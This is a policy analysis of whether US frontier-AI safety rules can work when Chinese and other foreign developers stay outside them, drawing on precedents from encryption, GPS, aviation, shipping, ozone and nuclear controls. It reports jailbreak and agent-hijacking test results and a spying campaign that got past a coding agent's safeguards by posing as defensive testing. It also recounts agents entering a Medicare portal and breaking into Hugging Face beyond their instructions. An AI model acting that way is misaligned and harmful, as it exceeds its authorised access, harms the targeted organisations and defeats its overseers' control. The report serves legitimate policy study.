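Chinese developers have also gained users abroad. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face. American safety rules can hardly be the cause, because the United States had almost no binding federal safety rules for models when this happened. The low prices and open weights of Chinese models are a more likely explanation.

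### Are Chinese developers unregulated?

The fear that stricter rules will push AI development abroad assumes that developers there are less careful. China does regulate its AI laboratories, though people who hold this view often describe them as unregulated. Graylin argues that China regulates AI more than the EU does. He lists checks before release, labels for AI-generated content, limits on addictive products and virtual companions, and liability for laboratories whose models cause harm. By his count, China's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models.

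That summary, from a speaker on a podcast, makes the rules sound more focused on frontier AI safety than they are. The checks before release cover political messaging as well as safety, and they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A lab can face a demanding review of what its chatbot says about Tiananmen Square without having to show that its model won't help someone break into a power company.

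Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest safeguards on Chinese models are weaker. In September 2025, CAISI reported on three models from DeepSeek and four from American developers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

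Later results are more mixed. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and allowed requests for help writing code to exploit software flaws. But it may be harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. Chinese developers evidently differ from one another, and some may be improving.

In their July 2026 test of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. However, the testers had switched off the safeguards around the American closed models to measure those models' maximum capabilities, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test is therefore a fair comparison of hacking ability but not of safeguards.

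CAISI is also not neutral. The administration assigned it to evaluate Chinese models as part of a plan for American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, the large gap in jailbreaking is hard to dismiss. Political bias is less likely in the K3 test because the British institute took part in it.

Chinese developers also publish less about safety. Chan credits them with detailed technical reports, but those mainly explain how the models work. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former US diplomat who wants to hold back China's AI industry, goes further and says that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory that publishes no safety tests has run any.

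None of this gives a value for the 1.5 in the worked example. A model that answers twelve times as many malicious requests does not necessarily cause twelve times the harm, because it may be less capable, and because anyone who runs an open model, American or Chinese, can remove its safeguards. An American company that moved to Singapore would presumably bring its own engineers and safety practices, so the CAISI results are a better guide to the effect of users switching to a Chinese model than to the effect of an American developer relocating.

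### The argument that China will win

The fear of losing ground to foreign rivals has had more political influence than the fear that companies will leave. When Trump withdrew the May 2026 draft of his order on frontier models, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

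Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this reasoning through earlier debates. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks said the success of DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke Order 14110.

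Many people who made the argument had money at stake, as Transformer points out. Transformer's own main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also has a position in the debate. Neither fact settles whether the argument is sound. For it to hold, a safety rule would have to slow American developers noticeably while Chinese developers kept their pace, and losing the American lead would have to do more damage than the rule prevented.

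The May draft probably wouldn't have slowed anyone much. It reportedly asked for access up to 90 days before release, and CAISI had found in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. While the government reviews a model, its developer can also use it internally and begin training the next one. The company would lose sales, which help pay for the next model, but it would not lose 90 days of research. A law that stopped training runs would slow developers much more.

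Graylin says he heard Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic explain in an interview that they would like to slow down but could not because China would not. He calls this "complete BS" because China already regulates its laboratories and they have kept up anyway. His reply is evidence against the claim that any rule would hand China the lead. It does not prove that a strict American rule would be harmless, because the Chinese rules mostly concern public services and content, and a review of dangerous abilities could take much longer.

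Chan and Transformer point out that Chinese policy concentrates on putting AI to use in factories, hospitals and public services. The government's AI Plus plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. If Beijing isn't racing for that goal, the United States is less likely to lose a decisive advantage by holding back. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing it, and the government could change its priorities if American developers seemed close to achieving it.

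The strongest version of the argument is about safety. If strict rules sent users from a well-protected American model to a Chinese one that answers most malicious requests under a simple jailbreak, the world could end up less safe. The CAISI results give this some support. Yet the same reasoning favours rules that prevent a lot of harm with little burden on developers, since few users would change models because of a short safety test. And an American lead makes people safer only if American developers are willing to give up some of it for testing and precautions.

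Talk of a race can also weaken support for precautions in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

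## How have rules for other technologies crossed borders?

Governments tried to control what foreigners did with other technologies long before AI. Six cases cover most of the available methods. The United States withheld the best versions of encryption software and satellite navigation from foreigners, who found or built substitutes. For aircraft, ships, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear equipment, governments made access to a market, a port or a supplier depend on meeting a standard, and most foreigners met it.

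### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the United States classed encryption products as munitions, so an exporter needed a separate licence for each customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that no statute restricted the use of encryption inside the country.

US export rules on encryption bound American exporters, and the government enforced them through a few large software companies. From 1992 those companies could get quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), a personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Breaking a 56-bit key, the US government standard since 1977, took about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work.

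The controls weakened security at home too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so Americans often got the same weak encryption as foreign buyers. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one. They judge that the policy held back the spread of encryption for forty of its fifty years.

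US export controls on encryption broke down in the 1990s, when software began to spread over the internet. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy that used keys far longer than the controls allowed for export. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year, then dropped the case. MIT Press had by then published the program's source code as a book in an easily scanned typeface, and the government did not try to stop it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, argued in court that publishing encryption code was protected speech. He won twice, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place because the rules had changed. The constitutional question was therefore never settled, and a developer that publishes model weights could raise it again.

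Foreign companies also sold encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and reportedly won half of the European market for internet banking software.

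Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The Commerce Department maintained in 2000 that the controls could be "very effective" because only a few countries could make highly sophisticated products and most of them shared American concerns. Hoffman's count gives this some support, since only 167 of the 805 products clearly used strong encryption, but a buyer needed only one of them.

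The allies did not maintain a common policy either. In 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to agree to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each kept the right to decide its own exports. Europeans then learned more about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network that many suspected of commercial spying, and their governments wanted strong encryption for protection. In January 2000 the United States largely stopped restricting exports by key length. In June the EU ended controls on exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed with similar changes in July.

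Websites continued to support the weak keys long after the export rules ended. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that in March 2015, 8.4% of the secure websites among the million most popular domains still accepted a type of 1990s export-grade encryption. An attacker on the network could force a connection to use it and, after a week of preparatory computing, break each connection in about a minute, whether the user was in the United States or abroad.

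### GPS and its substitutes

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast free signals worldwide. Until 2000 it deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability. Foreign users had no legal duty to do anything, but the US government could decide what they received because it controlled the satellites. It could cut off Claude Fable 5 in a similar way, by giving an order to Anthropic.

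In 1999 the European Commission proposed that Europe build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, for €2.2 to €2.9 billion. The Commission's *Galileo* (1999) describes earlier talks in which the United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. The United States offered to consider ending its deliberate degradation of the civilian signal and promising free access if Europe accepted GPS as the global standard. The Commission decided that this would leave Europe too dependent.

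President Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, making civilian positions up to ten times more accurate. The military kept the ability to deny signals in a particular region, according to *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000). Clinton had promised in 1996 to end the practice by 2006. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) attributes the early date partly to commercial users and partly to fear that degraded signals were encouraging other countries to build their own satellites.

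In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object that signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, might overlap with a planned American military signal. Europe went ahead with Galileo, and by 2003 Washington had accepted that it could not stop the project. The two sides agreed on compatible signals in June 2004, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004). Lewis concludes that trying to prevent foreign satellite programmes "does not work".

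Degraded signals were only one of Europe's reasons for building its own system. The Commission also wanted jobs and a share of a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005, and Lewis doubts that a more generous American offer would have dissuaded it. China was more directly concerned about losing access to GPS. In 1993 the Chinese container ship Yinhe was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days after the United States accused it of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran. China alleged that the Americans had jammed the ship's GPS. China began work on its own system, BeiDou, the next year, according to China Brief's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* (2024). BeiDou has covered the whole world since 2020, and in 2023 a US government advisory board called GPS "substantially inferior" to it.

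Substitutes on this scale take a long time to build. Galileo did not begin services until December 2016, and ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) reports that four first-generation satellites had not yet been launched as of July 2026. The United States therefore kept its advantage for years after Europe decided to end it. The United States has since given up the option of degrading the signal worldwide, because the newest GPS satellites do not have the feature, according to the US government's page *Selective Availability*.

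### Aviation: judging another country's regulator

An airline from Costa Rica needs permission from the United States to fly to Miami. Since 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed each foreign airline's home regulator instead of inspecting every airline itself. It checks whether the regulator meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016) also covers countries whose airlines only code-share with American ones, meaning that an American airline sells seats on their flights under its own flight numbers.

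The FAA publishes a rating for each country it assesses, Category 1 if the country meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US services but cannot add new ones. After an assessment in October 2018, Costa Rica lost the Category 1 rating it had held since 1996, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. It had regained the rating by April 2025, when the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

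When the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not open new US routes, and their American partners had to take their own flight numbers off Mexican flights. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained its Category 1 rating in September 2023. The United States could not legislate for Mexico, but the restrictions gave Mexico a good reason to change its own law. Mexico's regulator also supervises domestic flights, so strengthening it benefits passengers within Mexico as well as those bound for the United States.

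Countries find this easier to accept because they agreed to the standards when they joined ICAO. The FAA describes those standards as presumptively binding on member states. Restored ratings show that regulators respond, but it is hard to estimate from them how many crashes the programme has prevented, because flying became safer worldwide over the same period for many reasons. A bad rating also puts little pressure on a country whose airlines have no plans to serve the United States.

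### Shipping: inspection in port

Shipowners can register their vessels in almost any country, and some choose one that supervises them lightly. In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. They agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Canada and other European countries joined later.

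Inspectors check a ship's papers, equipment and crew against international conventions. If they find a serious danger, they hold the ship until the owner repairs it. A ship detained repeatedly can lose access to every port in the group. The authorities share their records, so an owner cannot escape a bad inspection in Rotterdam by sailing to Hamburg. They also rank the countries where ships are registered, and inspect ships from low-ranked countries more often.

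Under a principle called "no more favourable treatment", port inspectors hold a ship to a convention even if the ship's home country never ratified it. They can do this because the ship is in their country's territory. Owners comply because a detained ship earns nothing and still costs money every day.

Inspection makes owners fix the defects that inspectors find, but it misses others. The tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 although port inspectors had examined it several times. Inspectors also see only the ships that call at their ports. Many of the old tankers that now carry Russian oil avoid the ports of all Paris Memorandum members except Russia, which the group has suspended. These tankers still pass through the Baltic, where a spill would reach the other members' beaches, but the law of the sea limits what coastal states may do to passing ships.

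### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its drafters feared that a country could stay out, attract the factories that made these chemicals and sell to everyone else. Members therefore had to stop importing the chemicals on the treaty's original list from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to non-members in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these trade limits by showing that it met the treaty's targets.

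The Montreal Protocol bound its members, whose customs officers applied the limits at the border. A country outside the treaty broke no law by making CFCs, but it lost customers and suppliers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. A country can stay out with little loss if members buy a tenth of its refrigerators, but if they buy nine tenths, its manufacturers will probably demand that it join.

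Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Trade limits were only one cause. Chemical companies also developed substitutes. In 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Nobody can say with confidence how many countries would have joined for the money alone.

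Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was unusually easy to observe because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

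The treaty required members to consider restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Customs officers cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned, and in 1993 the members concluded that such restrictions were not feasible.

### Safeguards on nuclear exports

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The leading exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to sell sensitive items only to buyers that accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count nuclear material, check records and install cameras and seals. Since 1992 members have normally required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept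 safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material that did not come from the group.

The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export licences, which bind the seller. The buyer's government takes on duties by signing a separate agreement with the IAEA, which allows inspections on its soil. The US Commerce Department has no such standing permission to inspect a Malaysian data centre full of American chips.

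Buyers accepted the conditions because few countries could build a reactor, and a reactor needs fuel and parts for decades. Finance was another source of pressure. In the mid-1970s the United States threatened to withhold loans for an American reactor unless South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea gave up the plant in 1976.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty account for much of this, so the low number does not show how much supply conditions achieved. Supply conditions also failed in important cases. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.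 India's nuclear test had prompted one of the conditions, but in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from it at American urging.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Who was bound | Where governments could act | Why foreigners complied, or did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | American exporters | Software suppliers | Foreign buyers had no duty, and could copy programs or buy elsewhere | Worked for decades, then failed |
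| Degraded GPS signals | Nobody; the US controlled the service | Satellites | Users took what they got until substitutes existed | Europe and China built rivals over decades |
| US aviation assessments | Airlines seeking US services | Market entry | Countries wanted routes and code-shares | Several regulators improved; effect on crashes unknown |
| Paris Memorandum | Foreign ships in port | Ports | Detention is expensive | Owners repair defects; ships that stay away escape |
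| Montreal Protocol | Member states | Borders | Outsiders lost trade; poorer members got money | Universal membership and a near-complete phase-out |
| Nuclear supply | Exporters, and buyers that signed safeguards agreements | Suppliers and lenders | Few alternatives, and a long need for fuel and parts | Slowed the spread of weapons, with serious failures |

In the four more successful cases, governments mostly enforced standards that many other countries had accepted. The encryption and GPS policies served American security and often disadvantaged foreign users. Six cases cannot prove that this difference explains the results, because the successful rules also dealt with physical things. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that foreigners would treat a purely American AI standard as they treat ICAO's standards.

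Which precedents suit AI depends partly on whether a government can stop the product at a border, whether making it requires a scarce input, whether outsiders can observe compliance, and whether the leading states want the same result. The answers differ for chips, closed models and open weights.

### Chips and nuclear supply

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear equipment, because customs officers can stop them and few companies can make them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, said in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan produce the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. Suppliers with that much control could attach safety conditions to what they sell, as nuclear exporters do.

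The comparison with reactors is weaker once the chips arrive, because a chip runs for years without its maker, while a reactor's owner has to return to the supplier for fuel. McGuire estimates that stopping chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect, whereas an American cloud company could cut off a customer at once.

AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. They could count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use, but the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a model that breaks into banks. To tell the difference, AI inspectors would need the operator's records or monitoring built into the equipment.

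The biggest difference between nuclear and chip controls is political. Washington and Moscow were enemies, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. US chip controls are aimed at China, one of the two leading AI states. China is building its own chip industry in response, which makes chips look more like GPS in that respect.

### Closed models, satellites and ports

A closed model doesn't pass through customs, but the supplier's government can cut off its users, as with GPS. The GPS case suggests that other countries will pay a good deal for independence, even if they think a complete cut-off is unlikely.

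A government would have trouble building an equivalent of the most advanced AI from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of such AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a national project would have to catch up with systems that keep getting more expensive to build. Galileo's planners had years to match GPS, which changed slowly. But AI customers do not have to wait for their governments, because they can already download Chinese models that are good enough for many purposes.

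Aviation and shipping are better guides for foreign closed models entering a country. A government could test each model before admitting it, as a port inspector examines a ship, or admit models from any country whose regulator it trusted. The second method would spare small governments from testing every model themselves. It might also raise standards for models that never enter their markets.

Aviation regulators work from detailed common standards and decades of accident investigations, while AI regulators have much less agreement on what a safe model is or how to test for it. A developer can change a model or its safeguards the day after an inspection, whereas a ship's hull stays much the same between ports. A developer that does not want to sell in a market can ignore its inspectors, just as the owner of a tanker that never calls at a European port can ignore European inspectors.

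### Open weights and encryption

Open weights most closely resemble the encryption software of the 1990s. Published copies cross borders freely, and a rule that binds only American publishers would leave Kimi K3 available, much as the encryption rules left Brokat free to sell to European banks.

One programmer could write the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a large team. The few organisations that can train one are easier to find than the world's programmers, so governments have a better chance of acting before release than they had with encryption. That chance depends on the developer's own government, and it shrinks as models of the same ability become cheaper to train.

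The consequences may also differ when a rule fails. Pretty Good Privacy gave ordinary users strong encryption, and its spread did them more good than harm. If a model can help a novice attack a hospital's network, it would be much more serious if a rule against publishing it failed.

Trade limits like those in the Montreal Protocol have no obvious use against free downloads, which don't pass through customs and earn the developer no income that a ban could cut off. A group of countries could restrict trade in chips with countries that stayed out, or refuse to buy products that contain unapproved models. The second measure would run into the circuit-board problem, since a finished product may not reveal which model its maker used.

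## How much safety can one country's rules provide?

A US safety rule binds OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. How much protection it gives depends on the harm. A country can prevent some harms by itself, but others can happen if one careless developer anywhere has a capable enough model.

### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished weakest-link from best-shot public goods in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). His example of a weakest-link good is the sea wall around an imaginary low-lying island, where each resident builds the section along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so everyone is only as safe as the least careful neighbour makes them. With a best-shot good, such as defence against a single incoming missile, only the best effort counts, because one hit saves everybody.

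Scott Barrett applied these ideas to governments in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, which one capable country could solve for the whole world. Limiting climate change depends on the total of all countries' efforts.

Suppose two American developers and one foreign developer have care levels of 9, 8 and 2, and a US law raises both American levels to 10. Safety stays at 2 if it depends on the least careful developer (weakest link), rises from 9 to 10 if it depends on the most careful (best shot), and rises from 19 to 22 if it depends on the sum of all three (total effort).

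A careless AI developer matters only if its model is capable enough to do the damage. A chatbot from 2023 with no safeguards cannot take over a bank's network. The weakest link is therefore the least careful developer among those with sufficiently capable models, and that group grows as other developers catch up.

### Which harms depend on the least careful developer?

Preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks is largely a weakest-link problem, because attackers can choose their model. Strict safeguards on Claude do little good if an unguarded model can do the same job. But attackers have reason to use the leading models while those are clearly better. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got past the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing, and used the agent against about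 thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Chinese open models already existed, but the group used a closed American one, whose developer could watch for misuse.

Cyber defence is partly a best-shot good, meaning that the best single effort can protect everyone. If one laboratory's model finds a flaw in a browser and the browser's maker fixes it, users everywhere can get the fix. But each organisation still has to install it, and the AI-run attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

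Biological misuse also depends on the weakest link, since one capable model without safeguards could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A few months' warning probably helps less here than against a software flaw, because a software company can send out a fix in days, but a vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute. But an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can control some of these directly, for example by requiring checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

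Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The total damage from incidents so far is the sum of the damage each developer's systems have caused. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, including entry into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. A US rule that prevented such incidents would protect Australians too, whatever Chinese laboratories were doing.

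But if one uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage worldwide, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer able to build it. In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such a system might not be far off. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could turn the entire internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

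Many consumer harms are local. If a chatbot gives Danish patients bad medical advice, Denmark can regulate the companies that offer it there, and lax rules in Brazil don't put Danish patients at risk. But some harms that look local cross borders. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can generate sexual images of children. If it can, people can make those images wherever the model is available.

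### How far behind are other developers?

A domestic rule can help even with weakest-link harms if the most capable developers are based in the country that makes it, because dangerous abilities usually appear in their models first. Until developers abroad catch up, the rule covers every developer whose models have those abilities, and defenders can prepare.

Every model at the frontier from 2023 through December 2025 came from the United States, according to an index of general ability by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In a separate comparison covering the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months.

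*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the best public estimate for hacking. It puts leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, though UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. UK AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026, and that its results cannot be applied to other abilities, such as biology.

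The gap may be widening again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

All these figures compare released models. If American developers have stronger models they haven't released, their real lead is longer, but those models can also cause harm before anyone outside the companies has seen them.

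### What could Kimi K3 do?

Two tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, show more concretely what a trailing model can do. One of them, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and uses recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in building an attack, from reproducing a crash to running its own code on the target. K3 never reached the last stage but scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.

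The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker could try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route for the attack. The model also started with access to the network. Ten attempts are too few to establish the success rate, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

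The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on exploits. This would make sense if American models refuse most requests for exploit code, leaving rivals few good examples to copy. In that case, safeguards on American models would also limit foreign ones, but the institutes did not test this explanation.

### How many waiting periods would use up the lead?

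A rule that slows American developers gives defenders more time, but it also gives rivals a chance to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for legislation in November, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposal that would make developers wait after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

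Suppose American developers lead by six months, or 180 days, and each wait delays them by its full length. If rivals keep their pace, three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits would use up the lead.

But if the United States slows down, its rivals may slow down too, because some of their progress depends on American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. They distinguish the progress Chinese developers make with their own computing power, talent and data from the progress they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models.

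If each wait delays the leader by *d* days, and a share *k* of a rival's progress depends on the leader, it also delays the rival by *kd* days and shortens the lead by (1 − *k*)*d* days.

| Share of rivals' progress that depends on the leader | Lead lost per 60-day wait | 60-day waits that use up 180 days | 90-day waits that use up 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 3 | 2 |
| Half | 30 days | 6 | 4 |
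| Three quarters | 15 days | 12 | 8 |
| All | 0 days | The lead never runs out | The lead never runs out |

Nobody knows the true share. US agencies point to distillation, but analysts also credit Chinese developers with using computing power more efficiently (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). So the share is probably somewhere between zero and one. The slowdown would also take time to reach rivals, who could keep copying models already on the market.

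The proposed wait could even help rivals in one respect. It limits how developers use a new model in their own research, but not when they sell it. If an American company released the model immediately, a laboratory in Beijing could use it for AI research during the 60 days when the American company could not. Lawmakers could prevent this by delaying the release as well, but the company would lose sales.

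The table probably overstates how much each wait slows developers, because they can keep doing research with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. In the model, the 60-day waits together delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37 days. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

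On those figures, a six-month lead would shrink to 1 to 2.5 months even if rivals kept the same pace. However, both estimates come from the same project's modelling, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

A wait short enough to preserve most of the lead adds little time for safety work. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposal would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait. Over six more generations of models, the number Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

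### The case for acting alone

The United States can regulate the developers responsible for the most serious known loss-of-control incidents. People disagree about what went wrong at Hugging Face. Amodei blames misaligned agents for attacking targets nobody had asked them to. Woodward and Rogoyski think the models followed their instructions, and blame OpenAI for reducing the safeguards and failing to isolate the test environment. A US rule could address either cause by requiring developers to assess their models' alignment or secure their test environments.

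Such a rule may slow developers less than critics expect. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks and would give laboratories time to protect their weights and research secrets. Without better security, a rival could steal them and erase much of the American lead overnight.

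Parrack mainly argues that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage would take years to erase. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that speed it would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month, so it could regain a two-month lead in a little over two months.

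This case depends on export controls continuing to work and on American companies using the extra time well. Amodei thinks the companies could do so because today's models are capable enough to reveal how alignment fails, which he says was not true when people first called for a pause in 2023. Defenders would also have to use the time, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

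### The case that domestic rules are futile or harmful

Critics can reply that a delay of a few months makes little difference if the danger then becomes permanent. Even if an American developer perfectly guards a model with a dangerous ability, a foreign developer could publish a model with the same ability six months later, and nobody could recall it. This objection is strong for biological misuse if defenders need years to prepare, but weaker for a software flaw that a company can fix in a week.

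A rule would do harm if it let a less careful developer take the lead, whether by slowing American companies or by driving their work abroad. Leavy (2026) makes this point in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The danger would be greatest if the first developer to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else. The winner's care would then matter a great deal too, because finishing first makes no one safe if the developer cannot control its system. The argument for racing therefore holds only if American systems would be safe enough without the rule, or at least safer than those of whoever would overtake them.

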